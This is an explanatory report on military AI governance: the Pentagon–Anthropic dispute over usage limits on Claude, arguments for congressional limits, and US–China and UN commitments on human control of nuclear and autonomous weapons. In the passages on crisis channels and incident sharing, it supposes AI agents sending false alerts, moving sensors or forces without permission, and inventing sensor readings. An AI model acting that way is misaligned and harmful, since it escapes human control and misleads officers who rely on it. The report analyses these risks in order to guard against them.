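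In February, the Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, argued for relying on existing rules. Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict* quotes him as saying that mass surveillance of Americans "is illegal". The law of war also applies regardless of the contract. But the government can legally buy many records about Americans, and Pentagon policy permits autonomous weapons that pass a review or receive a waiver. Existing rules are adequate only if such purchases and weapons are acceptable, which is the point in dispute.

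Even if all four premises were true, they would support ending purchases from Anthropic, not a finding that it endangers national security. The government answers that cancelling a contract would not keep Claude out of other companies' products. That concern is real, but Michael never mentioned it in his memo, and Lin noted that ordinary procurement rules already appear to offer ways to handle risky subcontractors. A rule against usage restrictions in Pentagon contracts and subcontracts would have given the department nearly everything it wanted without accusing anyone of sabotage.

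### The developers' argument

The case for letting suppliers keep some limits has three premises:

1. Current models are not reliable enough for some military uses.
2. Developers know the faults of their models best.
3. The law has not caught up with what AI can do.
4. So developers should be able to keep limits on those uses until the models or the law improve.

The models' inconsistent answers in the crisis simulations are good evidence that they are unreliable. But how reliable a model needs to be depends on the task and on who would otherwise do it. A model that makes mistakes may still be better than an exhausted officer, and no public study compares Claude with trained staff at choosing real targets. Anthropic itself was willing to allow automatic missile defence, where hesitation may do more harm than a mistake.

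If a limit is based on reliability, it should include a condition for ending it. Anthropic has not published an error rate at which it would accept autonomous weapons. Without one, the Pentagon can reasonably suspect that a temporary technical objection will become permanent.

Developers know things about their models that buyers don't. In an email to Michael in January, Amodei wrote that the proposed limits came from Anthropic's understanding of its models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", not from doubts about the Pentagon's expertise in running operations. Anthropic has watched its models during training and in tests designed to make them misbehave. But military staff know more about the weapons, the enemy and the conditions in which they would use a model, and Anthropic may never learn how Claude performs in those conditions.

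Neither the developer nor the Pentagon can judge a model's reliability well without the other, so the developer's expertise is a better argument for disclosure than for a veto. The developer could report the model's known faults and error rates, and the Pentagon could then decide whether to use it. But the Pentagon is in a hurry and may ignore the warning.

Punishing a supplier also discourages honest warnings. In the California case, 38 people working in AI told the court that the government's measures could silence the professionals best placed to recognise catastrophic misuse. Their concern would apply even if the Pentagon were right to reject Anthropic's limits. An engineer who finds a flaw in a missile-warning tool should be able to report it without worrying that doing so will make the company look hostile.

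The argument that the law has not kept up with AI is strongest for surveillance. Amodei told the Pentagon that AI changes what is possible "in ways that existing law was not written to address". But legislators sometimes leave an activity legal on purpose, and a company cannot always tell whether a gap in the law is deliberate. The company's view of what the law should forbid is political, even when it is sensible.

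#### Rivals will supply the same service

Eight other companies have agreed to supply AI for the Pentagon's classified networks, so Anthropic's refusal affects the military's choice of model more than its actions. The refusal could even increase the harm Anthropic wanted to prevent, for example if the replacement model makes twice as many targeting mistakes.

Refusal still has a purpose despite this objection. Switching suppliers takes the buyer time and money, and legislators learn of a gap in the law from a public refusal. A willing rival also doesn't oblige a company to take part in something it thinks is wrong. But because the buyer can switch, one supplier's limit cannot reliably protect the public. Several suppliers could insist on the same limit, though they would then come much closer to the veto that Hegseth complained about.

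#### Suppliers cannot see classified use

A supplier can't see how the military uses its model, and it can't safely ask, as Anthropic found. It therefore can't know whether its limit is working.

The limit may still influence people who want to follow the contract, and military lawyers generally do. To check compliance, someone with a security clearance would have to inspect the records and report to a person outside the chain of command. A private company cannot create that inspector's role unless the government agrees.

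#### No one elected them

Voters cannot remove Amodei, and Anthropic has its own commercial interests and reputation to protect. This objection is much stronger against the limit on surveillance than against the limit on weapons, because no test can settle how much privacy citizens should give up for security. The weapons limit raises questions that an engineer can test, such as whether a model confuses ambulances with missile launchers.

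However, all suppliers make some moral choices about what to sell, and the state normally lets them. A refusal amounts to governing only when the buyer cannot buy elsewhere. Eight other suppliers were available, so Anthropic had very little power to prevent a lawful policy. A company that controlled the only capable model would have a much weaker claim to set its terms alone.

### The argument for Congress

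A third position is that neither the Pentagon nor its suppliers should set the most important limits:

1. Congress is elected, and the Constitution gives it power to make rules for the armed forces.
2. A statute binds every defense secretary and can apply whichever company supplies the AI.
3. Congressional committees can examine classified programmes that suppliers cannot see.
4. So Congress should decide which uses of military AI to forbid.

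Setting the limits by statute answers the main objections to leaving them to companies or to the Pentagon. Legislators have the public mandate that companies lack, and the Pentagon cannot remove a statutory limit by rewriting a directive or choosing a more compliant supplier. A company that refused a forbidden use would not lose business to a less scrupulous rival, because the Pentagon could not lawfully buy that use from either.

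American law would not bind China or Russia, so a ban could leave the United States at a disadvantage. The disadvantage would be small if Congress banned AI from making launch decisions, but it could be large if Congress banned drones that choose their own targets. A president could also object that detailed rules about targets interfere with the commander-in-chief's conduct of a war. That objection would be weaker if Congress banned a type of use and left individual operations to commanders.

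Another difficulty is that Congress acts slowly, passing only one main defence act a year. A ban on mass surveillance would not need revision for each new model, but limits based on reliability might. For those, Congress could set the test that an autonomous weapon must pass and let engineers update the methods, so that the limits would loosen as models improved.

The Anthropic dispute shows the risk of relying on congressional oversight. Section 3252 required Hegseth to tell congressional committees which milder measures he had considered and why they would not work. His letters did not do so, and Judge Lin noted that Congress did not ask for more information. The omission had legal consequences only because Anthropic sued. Most people under surveillance would never learn that they had grounds to sue, so a surveillance statute would also need inspectors with access to classified records.

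The two rulings also depended heavily on a few words. A safeguard written for an "adversary" protected Anthropic in California, but one written for "any person" did not in Washington. Legislators who want a limit to remain effective against a determined defense secretary would have to define its key terms narrowly and specify who can enforce them.

Congress may also fail to agree, and under "any lawful use" the Pentagon benefits if Congress sets no limits. This is the best argument for letting suppliers keep their own limits in the meantime, provided they publish them before the military depends on the product and drop them once Congress has clearly decided. Under the September ruling, however, a company that insists on such a limit risks losing its own contract and being excluded from other contractors' military work.

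## International commitments on human control

A law passed by Congress would limit only American forces, but a false alarm in Russia or China could start a war just as an American one could. States have also made promises to each other about human control of military AI, but none is legally binding. The United States and China have agreed on human control only over the decision to launch nuclear weapons, not over the warnings and plans that inform it.

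### Promises on nuclear weapons

| Year | Who promised | What people are to control | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Britain, France and the United States | "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions concerning nuclear weapons employment" | UN working paper |
| 2022 | Britain | Its own nuclear weapons, whatever AI its strategic systems contain | Defence AI policy |
| 2024 | The United States and China | "the decision to use nuclear weapons" | Leaders' statement after a meeting |

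The three-power paper has the broadest wording and closely follows the American policy of the same year. Shanahan points out that the paper never mentions AI. The Trump administration has since withdrawn related domestic guidance, so it is unclear whether the United States still supports the paper. In a separate policy, Britain promises human "political control", which protects the prime minister's authority to decide but covers less of what happens before the decision.

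The American and Chinese promise matters more politically because the two countries are rivals. President Biden and President Xi made it in Lima in November 2024, and both governments included it in their published accounts of the meeting. Shanahan, who calls it nonbinding, describes it as covering both the authorization and the execution of a launch. The published sentence mentions only the decision, so an agent that routed the order to the missiles afterwards would not clearly break the promise.

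Russia's published nuclear doctrine reserves the decision to use nuclear weapons to its president, but Russia appears to have made no comparable pledge about AI. Such a pledge would raise difficult questions about Perimeter, its Soviet-era system for semi-automatic nuclear retaliation.

In late 2025 the UN General Assembly passed a resolution on the possible risks of building AI into nuclear command, control and communications. More than 110 states voted for it, fewer than ten voted against it, including the United States and Russia, and over 40 abstained. The United States had rejected the idea of letting software launch missiles a year earlier, so a likelier objection is that the resolution covered whole command systems and that most of the states voting for it have no such systems to restrict. Assembly resolutions of this kind are recommendations, so this one does not bind the states that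 opposed it.

IPS's *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Decision-Making* (2026) quotes Vladislav Chernavskikh, a researcher at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, who suggested in March that the nuclear-weapon states, as a first step, formally recognise the principle of human control and spell out what it means. The Non-Proliferation Treaty's review conference, due that spring, was an obvious place to do so because all five recognised nuclear powers belong to the treaty. It is unclear whether the conference agreed on anything about AI.

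### What Trump and Xi agreed in 2026

Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists an AI Dialogue on risks and benefits, and a communication channel for AI incidents. It separately lists an agreement between the two militaries to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". It is therefore unclear whether an officer could use the AI channel to explain that an AI agent had moved forces by mistake.

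Xi and Trump met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the official Chinese account, Xi said both countries should guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control". Xinhua presented this as Xi's view, not as a joint pledge, and did not mention military decisions.

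BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the two leaders agreed to establish "minimum guardrails", and that Trump said they had discussed superintelligence without defining it. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported on the same day that Trump opposed worldwide rules for AI.

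The military part came from Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, in a CNBC interview the next day. Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes three descriptions of what the leaders had agreed:

- humans "should always be involved in any military decisions" that the technology makes;
- the technology "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions";
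- "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

No written statement released after the talks contains this agreement. On 28 November, Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the agreement would work.

Bessent's first version is much broader than the other two. Taken literally, it would rule out the automatic close-in guns that both navies use against missiles, so the leaders probably meant something narrower. Under the narrower versions, an agent could redirect a warning satellite or put another headquarters on alert by itself, as long as nobody counted that as a major action. "Involved" is also a weak word, because it covers the commander in the naval patrol example, who had four minutes and lacked the one fact that mattered.

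It is also unclear which technology the agreement covers. Bessent spoke of "SI", short for super intelligence. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that, according to the White House, the leaders agreed in September to use that term instead of "artificial intelligence". If "SI" is just a new name for AI, the agreement covers the models armed forces use today. But a government that wanted to avoid the agreement's limits could argue that it applies only to machines more capable than people, which would exempt a targeting program like Maven.

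The 2024 promise is narrower than Bessent's but better documented, because both governments published it. The only evidence of a military agreement in 2026 is a television interview with Bessent, who does not run the armed forces.

### Promises on autonomous weapons

In 2023 the United States launched a political declaration on military AI. More than 50 states had endorsed it by late 2024, though China and Russia had not. The declaration calls for senior officials to oversee the most consequential uses, and for safeguards such as the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. According to Shanahan, the original draft recommended human control over all actions critical to nuclear decisions, in nearly the same words as the three-power paper. The final version doesn't mention nuclear weapons.

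Governments also meet at summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), where support has fallen. In Seoul in 2024, about 60 states, including the United States, endorsed a "blueprint for action" that contained a sentence on human control of nuclear weapons. In A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 states present endorsed the final declaration, and the United States and China did not. Because the declaration was voluntary, refusing to endorse it is stronger evidence of a government's attitude than endorsing it would have been.

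The UN talks could produce binding law. They take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. Its review conference met in Geneva in November 2026. According to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), most participating governments argued that the existing laws of war were not designed for automated targeting. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one.

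*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) traces how delegates rewrote the text. Early in the week, a clear majority backed negotiations on a binding protocol by 2028.

| When | What the draft proposed |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol |
| Thursday evening | "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate"; "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
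| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to set out existing law |
| Friday night | An instrument with "binding and non-binding elements" |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Russia reportedly objected to the word "negotiate" until the end, and delegates heard that its team had no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations. Russia argued that existing law already governs these weapons, while the United States preferred voluntary norms. Under the final text, government experts will draft the instrument in 2027 and 2028, and states will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding.

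Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference, called this a "significant step forward" after more than ten years of talks. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate. Løvold thinks states serious about rules will have to pursue them elsewhere. Thöni is partly right, because the experts now have a text to produce and a deadline. But the states that weakened the mandate can block the result in 2028, and the mandate gives them no reason to change their minds.

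Supporters of bans on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions negotiated treaties outside the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons in 1997 and 2008, without waiting for the largest military powers. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons would bind the states that joined and might embarrass the others. The United States and Russia would probably not join, so the treaty would affect them mainly indirectly, for example if their allies refused to host or buy the banned weapons.

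Even a binding protocol on autonomous weapons would leave out much of the software used in military and nuclear command and control. For example, an agent that summarises intelligence for a warning officer does not select or attack targets, even if it strongly affects what the officer believes.

### Why agreement stops at the launch decision

A promise to keep people in charge of a nuclear launch requires a government to give up almost nothing, because leaders want that authority for themselves and no nuclear power says it plans to hand it to software. A promise about warning or planning could require a government to remove programs it already uses, or to forgo ones it thinks a rival is building.

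Governments would first have to agree on which systems the promise covered. Su and colleagues explain that in China, nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) refers mainly to the software and applications used for technical command and control. The American definition covers the whole infrastructure, from sensors to the links that carry orders. If both countries promised to keep language models out of NC3, the United States might think this included satellites and radars, while China thought it meant only a few programs at headquarters.

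#### Software cannot be counted

Arms control treaties have mostly limited things that inspectors can count. Missile silos are visible from space, and an inspector can check up close how many warheads a missile carries. A language model is a file that staff can copy to another building in minutes, and a computer that runs one warning program during an inspection could run a different one an hour later. Even inspectors who tested the model thoroughly would know only how that version behaved that day.

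The International Atomic Energy Agency can track nuclear material because it is scarce, physical and hard to make. Participants at the Federation of American Scientists' round table doubted that the agency would be a suitable model for overseeing AI. States developed nuclear weapons technology and still control it tightly, whereas private companies lead AI research and sell the results for civilian use. Governments can track some of the advanced chips used to train large models, but running one trained model takes far fewer chips than training it, and a command bunker could easily hold enough of them without attracting attention.

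#### Openness can help an attacker

A state that let inspectors examine its warning software would show a rival how to defeat it. If Russian inspectors learned that an American program ignores a kind of faint infrared signal, Russian engineers could try to make a real launch resemble that signal, or avoid the signal when they wanted to cause a false alarm. Sharing this information would be the most convincing way for American officers to reassure Russia that the program was cautious, but it would also be the most dangerous.

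#### Each side fears the other's speed

Su and colleagues describe how fear of falling behind could push a state to automate more of its nuclear forces or adopt launch on warning. Each state also has reason to fear missing a real attack, especially one by stealthy and precise weapons. If one side buys faster warning software because of that fear, the other may conclude that it is preparing to strike first, and may shorten its own procedures.

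This fear is only partly justified. A rival's faster computers don't make its missiles fly faster, and a state whose submarines can survive an attack doesn't have to respond quickly. AI that finds those submarines is a much stronger reason to worry. Shanahan warns that reliable tracking of submarines and mobile launchers could make a state doubt its ability to retaliate, and so increase the temptation to strike first. A limit on such tracking would address the cause of the haste, but it would be hard to write because navies use the same sensors to protect their ships from conventionally armed submarines.

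### What another state could check

The Federation of American Scientists recommends gradual norm-building and confidence-building measures rather than copying the treaties on nuclear weapons. It also proposes recurring dialogues and incident reports, mainly as links between government, AI developers and the military. Su and colleagues suggest that nuclear-armed states tell each other which features of an AI system they would find destabilising. Such measures let a state check a few things about its rival, but not its software.

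| Measure | What a rival could confirm | What it could not confirm |
|---|---|---|
| A published policy on AI in nuclear command | The wording, and whether later statements match it | Whether the software follows it |
| Exchanges on failures | Failures whose effects its own sensors recorded | Failures that left no trace outside |
| A crisis channel | That somebody answers, through regular tests | Whether the answer is true |
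| A joint warning centre | That both crews receive the same data there | What each side's own headquarters sees |

Washington and Moscow have experience with most of these. A 1971 agreement requires them to notify each other immediately if their warning systems detect unidentified objects that could create a risk of nuclear war. That agreement is binding, unlike the promises about AI, and it could serve as a model for the new channel between the United States and China. A version for that channel would also need to cover an AI agent that has sent a false alert or moved a sensor without permission.

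The two countries also ran a temporary joint warning centre in Colorado in the last days of 1999, because the change of date could cause software to report attacks that weren't happening. Russian and American officers sat side by side and watched American warning data. The governments later agreed to open a permanent centre in Moscow but never did.

In January 1995, Russian radar crews took a Norwegian research rocket for a possible missile. Norway had told the Russian government about the launch in advance, but the notice had not reached the crews. A channel for reporting AI incidents would have the same weakness if a foreign ministry answered it while the warning staff relied on other systems.

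The recipient must also believe the message. Suppose a state sees its rival's missile units leave their garrisons and thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that they are preparing to attack. The rival calls to say that an AI agent raised the alert by mistake. An honest government would make that call 95 per cent of the time, but an attacker might also make it 90 per cent of the time, so the call lowers the estimate only to about 9.5 per cent. If the rival also sends the units back to their garrisons, which an attacker would do perhaps 10 per cent of the time, the estimate falls to about 1 per cent. These figures are invented, but the example shows that a crisis channel works best when officers can back up their words with actions the other side can see.

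Sharing information about failures has a similar problem, because each state will prefer to report harmless ones. Even so, a report that a model had invented a sensor reading would be useful to a rival that used a similar model. Both sides want to avoid an unintended war, so they have more reason to be honest about accidents than about abilities.

### The value of a promise nobody can check

States have made unverifiable nuclear promises before. In 1994 the United States and Russia said they would stop aiming their long-range missiles at each other. Neither could check that the other had done so, and crews could have restored the old targets within minutes. Critics say such promises reassure the public without changing what states can do.

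Their criticism is fairly strong in the case of AI. The Soviet Union tested Perimeter's command rocket in 1984, but Blair's public account of the system appeared only in 1993, even though it had its own bunker and rockets. A program on an existing server could stay secret for much longer, so a government could break a promise about AI for years with little risk of exposure.

A promise can still affect people inside the government that made it. An officer ordered to connect an agent to a launch system could cite the president's public commitment, as could a lawyer reviewing the contract or a legislator questioning the budget. A breach that becomes known also does a government more harm if its commitment was public. These effects are stronger in countries with a free press and an independent legislature, so the same commitment probably restrains the US government more than the Chinese or Russian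 government.

Tariq Rauf, a former head of verification and security policy at the International Atomic Energy Agency, was more hopeful, telling IPS that the history of arms control shows even adversaries can agree on rules when their survival depends on it. That is true, but compliance with many agreements that limited weapons could be checked, at least by satellite. When nobody can check, a promise is most believable if the state has little reason to break it. States have little reason to break the promise to keep humans in control of nuclear launches, which makes it believable but also means it changes little. A promise to keep language models out of missile warning would change much more, but a rival would have good reason to doubt it.

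A narrower promise about warning would be easier to believe. For example, each government could promise that at least one sensor feed will reach its warning officers without passing through an AI model. States would not have to give up software or reveal how it works, and each has its own reasons to want such a feed. A rival could not inspect the feed, but the officers on duty would know at once if it was missing.
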